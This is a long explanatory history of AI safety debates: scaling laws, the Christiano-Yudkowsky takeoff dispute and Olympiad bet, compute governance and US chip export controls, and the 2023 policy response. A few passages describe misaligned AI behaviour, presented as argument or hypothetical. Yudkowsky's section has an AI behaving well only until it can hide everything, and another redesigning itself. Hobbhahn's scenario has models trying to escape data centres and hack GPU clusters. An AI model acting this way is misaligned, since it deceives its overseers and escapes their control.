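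Returns diminish steeply. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters (2^(1/0.076)). A similar law holds for compute, with an exponent of 0.050, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that each doubling of model or dataset size lowers the loss by only a few percent.

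However, the trends were regular, and some held across more than seven orders of magnitude. The details of the design hardly mattered. For example, the ratio of a network's width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. By their formulas, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on about 1.9 times as much data. They cautioned that the curve had to flatten eventually, since the loss can't reach zero.

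These results fitted Christiano's picture better than Yudkowsky's. Developers with a lot of money could improve AI without waiting for a deep insight, and could predict roughly how much better the next model would be. But the formulas predict loss, and it was unclear what a model with lower loss would be able to do.

### GPT-3

OpenAI tested the trend on a large scale with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described a model built in much the same way as its predecessor, GPT-2, but with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many. The loss followed the power law with only small deviations as training compute rose by two more orders of magnitude.

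Developers had usually needed thousands of labelled examples to adapt a language model to a new task. GPT-3 could often pick up a task from 10 to 100 examples that a user typed in before the question, with no change to its parameters. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability. GPT-3 answered 71.2% of questions correctly on a trivia benchmark, ahead of systems trained specifically for it. When Brown and colleagues asked people to distinguish GPT-3's short news articles from real ones, people were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

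On most tasks, accuracy rose fairly smoothly with model size, but arithmetic was an exception. The second-largest model in the study, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of two-digit additions right and fewer than 10% of three-digit ones. The full GPT-3 got 100% of the two-digit additions right and 80% of the three-digit ones. It had probably not memorized the answers, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test.

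How sudden this was depends on the measure. The full model was 13 times as large as the next one down, and Brown and colleagues trained no models of intermediate size, so a steep but continuous rise would have looked like a jump. The scoring also made the rise steeper, because an answer counted only if every digit was right. If a model's chance of getting each of three digits right rises from 45% to 93%, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 9% to 80%. Whole-answer accuracy is still the relevant measure for someone who needs correct sums.

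GPT-3 also had odd gaps. It could not spell a word backwards, and it struggled to judge whether one sentence followed from another. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a workshop where researchers found it remarkable that the model's abilities came from just adding parameters and data. Several expected improvement to continue with even larger models. One compared working on such models to running a particle accelerator, because it took many people with different skills.

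### How research changed

Christiano had meanwhile joined OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team working on language model alignment, according to Filan (2021). Funders also became more interested. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff proposed working on existing models that already were, or could become, better than people at a particular task. The proposal was personal, and Open Philanthropy was very uncertain whether to prioritise such work and was not inviting applications.

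In 2017 MIRI began a research programme, most of it unpublished, to find new foundations for AI that people could understand and align. The programme deliberately avoided gradient descent, which trains language models by repeatedly adjusting their parameters to reduce the loss. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Some staff left. Soares was unsure whether the programme had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, but he said progress had been too slow given how soon he thought AGI might arrive.

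Soares blamed this on slow progress and did not mention GPT-3, so it doesn't read as an admission that language models had proved MIRI wrong. MIRI also continued some of its older mathematical work on idealised agents. It remained pessimistic about most of the alternatives and thought its next projects were unlikely to resemble those popular elsewhere. One of its own researchers, Evan Hubinger, had spent part of the year comparing 11 proposals, most of them prosaic, for making advanced AI safe.

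The statement is good evidence of how much weight the scenarios received, though. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, and Open Philanthropy supplied $4.38 million of its funding. For more than three years, MIRI's largest research effort focused on a kind of AI that nobody was close to building, even though Christiano had publicly argued for working on the other kind before that effort began.

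It is harder to say how much an earlier change of direction would have achieved. Much of what researchers now do with language models requires a model that can follow instructions or learn from a few examples, and before 2020 models could barely do either. Researchers could have developed methods and trained staff in the meantime, but many of the most useful experiments would have had to wait for better models.

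### The exchange of 2021

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay passage by passage, and the two then discussed it. Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would come first, but disputed that a small difference in design would mean a small difference in effect. He asked which company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value.

One of Yudkowsky's examples was a nuclear chain reaction, in which the neutrons from each round of fission cause the next. Whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on how many neutrons each one leads to in the next round, on average. A reaction that starts with a million neutrons has about 45 left after 10,000 rounds if the average is 0.999, but about 22 billion if it is 1.001. Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI might have a similar threshold, in which case a mediocre self-improver might appear only a month, or even an hour,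 before a great one.

He also described thresholds at which a slight rise in an AI's ability would completely change the behaviour people see. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave well, because people would catch it if it didn't, but once it is sure it can hide everything, it is free to misbehave.

Yudkowsky thought that measuring takeoff by world output was a mistake, because laws and bureaucracy would stop weaker AI from changing the economy much. Designing a vaccine in an hour would achieve little if approval and manufacturing took as long as before. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until the world suddenly ended. If he was right, there would be no warning in the economic data, and years of ordinary growth would not be evidence against his view.

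Yudkowsky pointed out that only a modest number of genes separates chimpanzees from humans, so a small change to a mind can open up many new abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. Christiano had explained why evolution might have skipped the intermediate stages, but Yudkowsky thought he hadn't shown that such stages exist for AI.

Yudkowsky conceded that gradient descent could absorb huge numbers of shallow patterns, which gave GPT-3 a broad but "weirdly shallow" generality. He thought AI that advanced this way might follow a somewhat smoother path, but he didn't think this would stop somebody from finding a deeper kind of generality later.

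Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. A four-year doubling of world output was the obvious candidate, but Christiano noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world ended.

### The Olympiad forecasts

They did find one useful disagreement. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for pre-university students with six very hard problems, and about 8% of contestants win gold. In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky gave their chances that an AI built before the contest would reach gold standard in any year from 2022 to 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, where Christiano later set out the terms, gives these final figures:

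- Gold medal: Christiano 8%, Yudkowsky more than 16%
- Solving the hardest problem: Christiano 4%, no figure from Yudkowsky

Christiano had raised his estimate to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. For scoring, he took Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit for having given that outcome twice the probability Christiano did (16 ÷ 8). If none did, Christiano would earn roughly an eighth of a bit for having given that outcome about 1.1 times the probability Yudkowsky did (92 ÷ 84).

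Google DeepMind's systems reached silver standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, solving four problems and scoring 28 points out of 42. Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days. The company reached gold a year later. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that a version of its Gemini language model solved five problems and scored 35 points, working in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5-hour limit. The Olympiad's coordinators marked the answers. OpenAI had also reached gold level, according to Jackson (2025), in *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*.

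The terms caused some confusion. Early in the conversation, both men had spoken of what would be possible by the end of 2025. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano argued for the stricter version, in which the AI had to exist before the contest. The market resolved to yes, and a commenter on his original post reports that he confirmed the result. The result doesn't settle his 4% forecast, since an AI can solve five of the six problems without solving the hardest.

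So the result modestly favoured Yudkowsky, by a factor of two on Christiano's scoring. He had still thought gold unlikely, if 16% is taken as his forecast, and one commenter on the bet had given it a 30% chance. Christiano warned that neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought very carefully about the question.

The result has more bearing on takeoff than the score suggests, because Christiano had written down in advance how it would change his mind. He said a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard, or fast, takeoff from 30% to 50%. That moves the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, which implies he considered gold about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as if it wasn't. He thought gold would show that takeoff depended more on engineering effort and social factors than on slow, smooth scaling. But he also said the bet revealed little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields,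 because few people had been working on automated proof.

How AI won the medal supports that caution. AI went from silver to gold in a year by solving one more problem, which looks like fast but continuous progress. The method changed more, from specialised proof systems to a general language model. A commenter on the bet noticed that people had tended to conflate slow timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both. The Olympiad result is clear evidence against his timelines but only weak evidence against a smooth takeoff.

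### Three claims about fast takeoff

Yudkowsky's "brain in a box" scenario combined three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that powerful AI needs a new architecture, that a hidden project will build it, and that the final phase will be fast.

The claim about architecture has held up worst. GPT-3 had almost the same design as GPT-2, and Kaplan and colleagues found that most design details had little effect. Developers later added new training methods. Luong and Lockhart credit some of the Olympiad result to reinforcement learning and to a technique that explores several solutions at once, but they applied both to a language model. No one wrote a seed AI. In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that AI had turned out even simpler than he expected, which put reality further from Hanson's view than his own view was. He has a point, because a single general method did replace many specialised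 tools. But GPT-3 learned from 570 gigabytes of other people's writing, which fits Hanson's view that a mind's power comes mostly from its content. The last step may also still need an idea nobody has had.

The hidden-project scenario has also matched events poorly, at least in its original form. The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors, who trained the model on a cluster supplied by Microsoft and published their results. AI systems from two rival companies reached gold at the Olympiad within days of each other. For years, people have been able to use and study useful systems before stronger ones arrived, much as Christiano expected. But this long public record of weaker models does not rule out a project hidden inside a large company rather than a basement. In his 2021 comments, Yudkowsky imagined an AI inside Google DeepMind that first helps with a dozen ordinary experiments, then redesigns itself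 while managers argue about whom to tell.

The speed of the final phase is still uncertain, even if progress is gradual, because a continuous takeoff can also be fast. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compares such a takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, whose slopes are also continuous.

Forecasters who expected continuous progress have often expected it to be fast. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson estimated how long AI would need to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. If AGI arrives this century, he gave a 25% chance that this would take less than a year and a 50% chance that it would take less than three. For AI research alone, he gave a 10% chance of less than a year and a 30% chance of less than three. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates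 how long a gap will separate AI able to do nine in ten knowledge-work jobs from AI that clearly surpasses the greatest human geniuses in nine fields out of ten. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under a year and a 50% chance that it is under four. He thinks the smarter AI will probably arrive before the economy has finished absorbing the earlier kind.

Results from 2026 make a fast final phase easier to believe. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced its reasoning test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every task and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). That run used a test setup adapted for the model, which scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Even the lower score is a very large rise in eight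 months. It is weaker evidence of discontinuity, because the makers of such tests choose tasks that current models fail. Scores therefore start near zero and can rise quickly once models pass some level of ability, as GPT-3's did in arithmetic.

AI's growing part in AI research is more important, because that is where recursive self-improvement would begin. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that rate held throughout, they went from a little under a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts to more than twice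 as efficient in ten months, through steady improvement rather than a single leap.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human judges and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it. According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, the Anthropic Institute wrote in an article that Anthropic's Claude models can match or surpass people at writing code and running experiments, but that people are still clearly better at research taste. If models' research taste improves slowly, that could limit how much automation speeds up research.

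Some researchers expect that to take a long time. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Christiano could still turn out to be wrong by his own test. World output is growing far more slowly than 19% a year, and even if growth rose to that rate immediately, output would not double until the end of 2030. An intelligence explosion before 2029 that quickly reached the economy would therefore probably count as a fast takeoff, despite the weaker systems that came first. Full automation around 2040 would leave plenty of time for a slow takeoff.

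## 2018 to 2026: computing power becomes something governments control

The scaling laws of 2020 implied that anyone who wanted much better AI would need much more compute, and would have to buy or rent thousands of specialised chips to get it. Governments can order sellers not to supply those chips, as the United States did against China in October 2022. Few people in the AI safety community had worked on the subject by then, and critics say the community should have anticipated such an order.

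### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Developers make AI out of data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and the resulting trained models are files. Anyone who gets a copy can use it without depriving the original owner, and nobody can reliably take it back. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects, so only one group can have a given chip at a time.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four properties that make compute a good target for rules:

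- It is detectable. Training a leading model often takes thousands of chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity.
- It is excludable. A seller or a government can keep chips from a particular buyer.
- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and look up how fast they are.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. A few companies dominate the design of AI chips, the factories that make them and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

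Quantifying compute takes only multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip introduced in 2022, can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 of them for 60 days and keeps them busy 40% of the time. The total is

1,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 5.2 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

or about a fiftieth of the 10^26 that President Biden's 2023 executive order used as its threshold for reporting a training run. There is no comparable way to add up how many good ideas a laboratory has had.

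The chip supply chain is concentrated partly because entering it is expensive. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2023), a new state-of-the-art factory may cost as much as $20 billion, including the research needed to develop its manufacturing processes. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced lithography machines, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the most advanced chips. A country that loses access to these suppliers can't replace them in a year or two.

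There were also few large customers. In the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Heim, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimated that fewer than 100 customers worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were using more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time. A training run of that size cost only a few million dollars, well below the most a rich company could spend.

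Heim suggested that governments could reach most of these developers through the cloud companies that rent chips to them. He wanted something like a register of everyone with more than 5,000 chips, and information about who was using a lot of them. Cloud companies usually can't see what their customers are computing. Netflix rents computers from Amazon, a direct competitor, because it trusts that Amazon can't look inside. But a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how many hours, which is enough for the multiplication above.

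Sastry and colleagues describe three things governments could do with this kind of control. They could watch who is developing what, for example by keeping an international register of AI chips. They could influence who gets to build AI and how quickly, by steering chips towards some projects and away from others. They could enforce rules, perhaps with chips that cannot connect into clusters above a certain size, or with training runs that start only when several parties agree. The 19 authors disagreed about which of these policies would be desirable, if any. They warned that careless rules could expose private data and trade secrets or give too much power to whoever controls the chips, and they recommended leaving small-scale computing alone.

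### How attention grew

*Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay from about 2012 on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, had already made part of the case for controlling compute. Moore's law is the long-running tendency for the number of transistors on a chip to double every few years. The essay argues that states could slow it because the semiconductor industry depends on a few very expensive factories, which are vulnerable to governments but not to terrorists or other small groups. It concludes that global regulation of these factories could delay brain emulation, and says people had almost entirely overlooked the risk to them.

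Hanson had asked people to take the emulation scenario more seriously. Emulation needs enormous computing power, so anyone thinking about it had a reason to ask where the chips would come from. People had little reason to ask that about Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a small team writes a clever program.

Interest in computing power picked up in 2018. In March, Hwang (2018) argued in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that hardware affects how fast machine learning advances, which methods researchers choose and where people can use the results. Chips that need a lot of electricity, for instance, can't be used everywhere. Sastry and colleagues later credited Hwang as one of the first to point out that compute mattered for governance.

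In May, two years before the scaling laws, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published an analysis called "AI and Compute". It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, according to VentureBeat's *Computing power is shaping the future of AI*. That is about elevenfold growth a year (2^(12/3.5) ≈ 10.8). The amount of computation a dollar could buy had recently been doubling only every three to five years, or growing by 15% to 26% a year, so cheaper computing explained little of the increase. Most of it had to come from developers using more chips, running them for longer or switching to chips better suited to the work, and they could not keep that up for long without very large purchases.

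*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), the research agenda of the Future of Humanity Institute's governance centre, published that August, shows roughly how much weight compute had at the time. It cites the growth figures and Hwang's paper, and lists compute first among the likely inputs to AI progress, followed by talent, data, insight and money. Dafoe asks how somebody might close off "assets (like compute)" and what the advantages and disadvantages would be. The agenda has sections on inequality, surveillance, public opinion and arms races, but none on governing compute.

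The agenda did contain some of the problems that compute governance later tried to solve. Dafoe thought that countries would be more likely to cooperate on AI if they could check compliance quickly and publicly, and that this looked harder for AI than for other fields. One institution he considered was modelled on an early proposal for nuclear energy, in which an international agency would control the dangerous materials itself. Chips are an obvious candidate for AI's equivalent of uranium, and Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the comparison.

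In 2019, more than three years before the export controls, Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research institute in Washington, with a five-year grant of $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Over the next two years the Center published detailed research on AI chips and on the countries and companies that make them. The grant was large, averaging $11 million a year, compared with the $7.4 million that MIRI spent in 2020. Only part of it paid for work on chips, since the Center also studied other subjects.

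There were still few specialists. Heim came to the subject in 2021, when he spent about 300 hours on a series of articles about compute to test whether the work suited him. He found little published research or data on compute trends. He found more agreement about what to do with compute than about other parts of AI governance, since most people he spoke to wanted to restrict access for less cautious developers. In a footnote he called it "somewhat likely" that governments would restrict exports of AI hardware more harshly within the next decades, and might even classify it legally as a weapon. Harsher export restrictions came about a year later.

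Yudkowsky also changed his emphasis, and by 2023 he was calling for a cap on compute and for governments to track sales of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training. DatacenterDynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* takes its title from the most drastic part of his proposal.

### The export controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the controls have expanded ever since, "albeit in fits and starts". It says they are meant to limit Chinese companies' access to the compute they need to develop and use frontier AI, for both military and civilian purposes.

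The 2022 limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia started selling China a version with slower connections. The Bureau closed that loophole a year later.

In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, the Bureau issued a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing requirements and added controls on the weights, or parameters, of certain AI models. Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It formally withdrew most of the rule, including the controls on weights, only in November 2026. During the eighteen months in between, exporters had trouble telling which parts still applied.

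Chinese companies could still rent access to chips they weren't allowed to buy. The existing controls applied to shipments of chips, so a customer in China could use a data centre in Malaysia without any chips entering China. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman, told Congress that this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). His bill to extend the controls to remote access passed the House.

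The Bureau's new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it aims to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster describes how it works:

1. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to certain companies.
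2. Those companies are ones whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China.
3. Compute is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
4. The requirement also covers later transfers, so a data centre can't get its chips for one set of customers and then switch them to Chinese ones.
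5. Data centres that were already providing this much compute have 90 days to get a licence or may face export restrictions.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Bureau considers chips especially likely to be diverted there. Many American companies operating in these countries are exempt.

Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. If they were busy 40% of the time, they would take more than ten years to do 10^26 operations. The threshold is therefore far below what a company would need to train one of the largest models. A company could stay under it by renting a little from each of many unconnected data centres, but that would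 help little with training, which works best when chips exchange data very quickly.

Heim had seen the cloud as an advantage for regulators, because a cloud company can cut off a suspicious customer at any time, while a chip is much harder to control once it leaves the country. He and Lawler were both right, since renting makes compute easier to control if the data centre's owner has to follow the rules, and harder if the owner is in another country and doesn't have to ask who its customers are.

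### Smuggling, better algorithms and slow hardware

The rule came a week after Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to run Megaspeed International, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. An investigation advertised alongside The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* says these ties enabled more than $7 billion in chip sales to China. That would be about 200,000 chips at $35,000 each, including each chip's share of the server.

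Large quantities of chips are easy to detect in principle, but officials need to know where the chips went after the first sale. The Commerce Department says it started investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. Senate proposals would require the department to track AI chips, much like the register that Sastry and colleagues discussed.

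Better algorithms are a slower but probably harder problem, because they reduce the compute a developer needs for a given ability. One H100, busy 40% of the time, does about 1.2 × 10^22 operations in a year. A training run of 10^26 operations is about 8,000 times as large (roughly 2^13). So if the compute needed for the same result halved every year, one person with one chip could repeat that training run after 13 years. If it halved every eight months, this would take less than nine years, and faster chips would shorten both estimates. Wiblin and Harris similarly give compute governance a decade or two before people could train dangerous models at home, and stopping that would require monitoring nearly everyone's computers.

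Heim answered that the leading developers would be much further ahead by then. At the time, the compute they used was doubling every six months, faster than the compute needed for a given ability was falling. Governments and large companies would therefore have better models than a criminal with a home computer, and could use them for defence. He thought that controlling compute would mainly give people time to prepare. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that such controls do little about dangerous specialised systems that don't need much compute.

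Rules that depend on new chip features take years to have any effect. Engineers have to develop the feature, governments have to require it, and the new chips have to replace or outnumber the old ones. The last step could be fairly quick while the industry is growing fast. If the world's total AI compute doubled every year and all new chips had the feature, they would make up half the total after one year and seven-eighths after three. But the remaining eighth might still be enough for a very large training run. The feature also has to withstand attempts at removal by people with physical access to the chip. Heim said that policymakers "just always love hardware" and that he had to keep telling them it wasn't secure. Reporting rules for large training runs avoid most of this delay because they work with existing chips.

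### Was the community late?

For the years before about 2012, it would be hard for a critic to show that the evidence justified more work.

AI experiments at the time used little compute and ran on general-purpose machines, so any limit strict enough to stop them would also have stopped companies from running their own servers. The Singularity Institute had considered global restrictions on AI and expected AI's benefits to make a treaty hard to enforce. If a few people in a basement could build a seed AI, controls on chips would have been nearly useless, because the project would never buy enough chips for anyone to notice.

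The old scenario therefore led people who believed in it to overlook this option. They assumed the decisive project wouldn't need many chips, so controlling chips would have seemed of little use, however well governments could do it.

That assumption became much harder to defend in 2018. The growth figures came from OpenAI, and one of the two people who wrote them up had discussed strategy with MIRI five years earlier. Dafoe's agenda cited the figures within months. Someone who took them seriously could have worked out that leading developers would soon depend on huge orders from a few suppliers. In 2021 a newcomer could still survey much of the field in 300 hours, which suggests the subject was getting too little attention.

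Open Philanthropy's grant is the best evidence against the charge that the community was late. Less than a year after "AI and Compute" appeared, the community's largest funder was paying for an institute that studied chips, so it can't have missed the subject entirely. The charge applies more to the community's researchers than to its main funder, and more to the years from 2018 to 2022 than to the decade before.

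### What earlier work could have changed

More work would probably not have brought the controls much sooner. The United States wanted to stay ahead of China in AI and had reasons to restrict chips whether or not anyone worried about misalignment. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology may have had some influence, since its founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the White House staff in 2021, but it's hard to say how different the 2022 policy would have been without it.

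Diplomacy has also affected the timing of export restrictions. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. A stronger argument about AI safety would have been unlikely to change that decision.

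Earlier work could have done more to improve the design of the rules. Four years passed between the first controls and the rule on remote access, although companies were already renting chips through the cloud in 2022. If engineers had started in 2018 to develop tamper-resistant ways for chips to report their location, the feature might have been ready for the chips that companies bought in large numbers from 2023. An earlier remote-access rule and location reporting would both have served the government's own aims, so officials had a reason to consider them.

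Making the controls serve safety would have been harder. Heim suggested in 2023 that the United States and its allies could supply AI chips only to buyers who followed rules for responsible use. Under the November 2026 rule, the location of a data centre customer's headquarters determines whether the licence requirement applies, and a reckless American developer faces no new restriction. Researchers could have had a detailed alternative ready by 2022, but officials would still have needed a reason to impose it on their own companies.

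Earlier advocacy could also have done harm. Dafoe warned in 2018 that countries racing for an advantage in AI would be tempted to give up caution, and export controls may have intensified the race with China. They also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, a few companies in friendly countries will no longer control the supply, and any later agreement to limit dangerous training runs will have to cover China's factories as well.

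## 2023 to 2026: governments act after being expected not to

The export controls were an early sign that a government would treat advanced AI as a matter of national security. Much of the AI safety community had expected governments and the public to pay little attention until it was too late to help.

### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled out a questionnaire in a room where smoke began to appear. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student had responded independently at the 75% rate, at least one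 would have responded in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25^3).

Yudkowsky's explanation was that people don't want to look frightened of something harmless, so they stay calm and watch the others, who are doing the same. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, but an alarm makes the possible fire common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else knows about it, so they can leave without looking foolish.

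He argued that AGI would have no such alarm. Leading researchers had said they would believe AGI was close when they could see how to build it with current tools, when their own work stopped feeling so difficult, or when an AI seemed impressively smart in ways they couldn't explain. He thought that by then AGI would be about to arrive or already there.

He therefore objected to waiting for a clearer signal before working on safety. In an example he borrowed from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people who knew that aliens would land in thirty years would start thinking about it immediately. Anyone who sincerely preferred to wait would have a schedule of what to do and when. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his conclusion that people who won't act without an alarm will "not act at all until after it's essentially over, in the average case".

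The essay was mainly about researchers and the public, not legislation. But it fitted Yudkowsky's older scenario, in which a small project gives the authorities nothing to react to until the last few weeks. Some readers doubted that every alarm would fail. One suggested that an accident on the scale of Chernobyl might serve as one. Another later pointed out that ChatGPT already seemed fairly smart in conversation, and asked whether that made it AGI.

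The expectation that governments would not act outlasted the basement scenario. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, described a future in which AI improves gradually and fails in public. Somebody uses an AI model to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people. Another model tries to start a cult that will free it, then attempts to escape its data centre. A medical AI hacks a large cluster of GPUs and tries to recruit ordinary people for an experiment. In the story, people worry about these events for a few days and then forget them, as they would forget an oil spill.

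Stefan Schubert, another researcher, thought this implausible. People understand oil spills, so one spill doesn't normally make them fear many more. An AI disaster would come from a new and poorly understood technology that was becoming much more powerful every year, so he expected far more alarm. Separately, he thought governments were stronger relative to companies' economic incentives than Hobbhahn assumed, and he wasn't convinced that their response would be badly misdirected.

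Cotton-Barratt and Ord had also predicted such attention in 2014, but as part of the slow-takeoff scenario, for which they advised doing less of the technical work.

### The reaction of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they wouldn't, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Neither the pause nor the moratorium happened.

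In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement partly served as the fire alarm that Yudkowsky had said AGI lacked. Scientists and politicians could now talk about extinction without seeming eccentric, though the statement did not establish that AGI was near.

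On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. Two days later, Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration there accepting that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. Britain and the United States also each set up an institute that autumn to test advanced models.

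### Barnett's case for expecting regulation

In November 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, argued that these events refuted what he called the "assumption of an inattentive humanity". Many stories about AI disasters assumed that society would do nothing serious about the risk unless people from the safety community intervened. Barnett thought this assumption was reasonable if AI had no large visible effects until just before an intelligence explosion. But the letters, hearings and executive order had come while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy. If language models could cause this much concern, more capable systems would presumably cause more.

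Barnett therefore expected governments to adopt broad safety rules by default and to make them stricter as AI improved. He gave three reasons: people think ahead and often listen to experts, AI would improve gradually enough for them to study its failures, and people naturally care about not being killed by AI.

He advised the community to work on neglected problems rather than ones regulators would solve anyway. He thought regulators would probably deal with deception by AI systems, because researchers would demonstrate it in experiments and the evidence would build up. He was less confident that anyone would deal with a slow, long-term drift in AI systems' values.

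He also worried more about bad laws than about a lack of laws. In 1998 the US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which made it illegal to break digital locks on copyrighted works even when the copying was lawful. Some critics say this discouraged cryptography research while doing little to reduce piracy. Barnett wanted advocates to spend less time demanding regulation and more time making it precise.

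Some readers drew almost the opposite conclusion. They said the policies of 2023 had taken a huge amount of work by people in and around the safety community. If so, advocacy had worked, and cutting back on it would be a mistake, particularly as opponents of regulation were starting to lobby harder.

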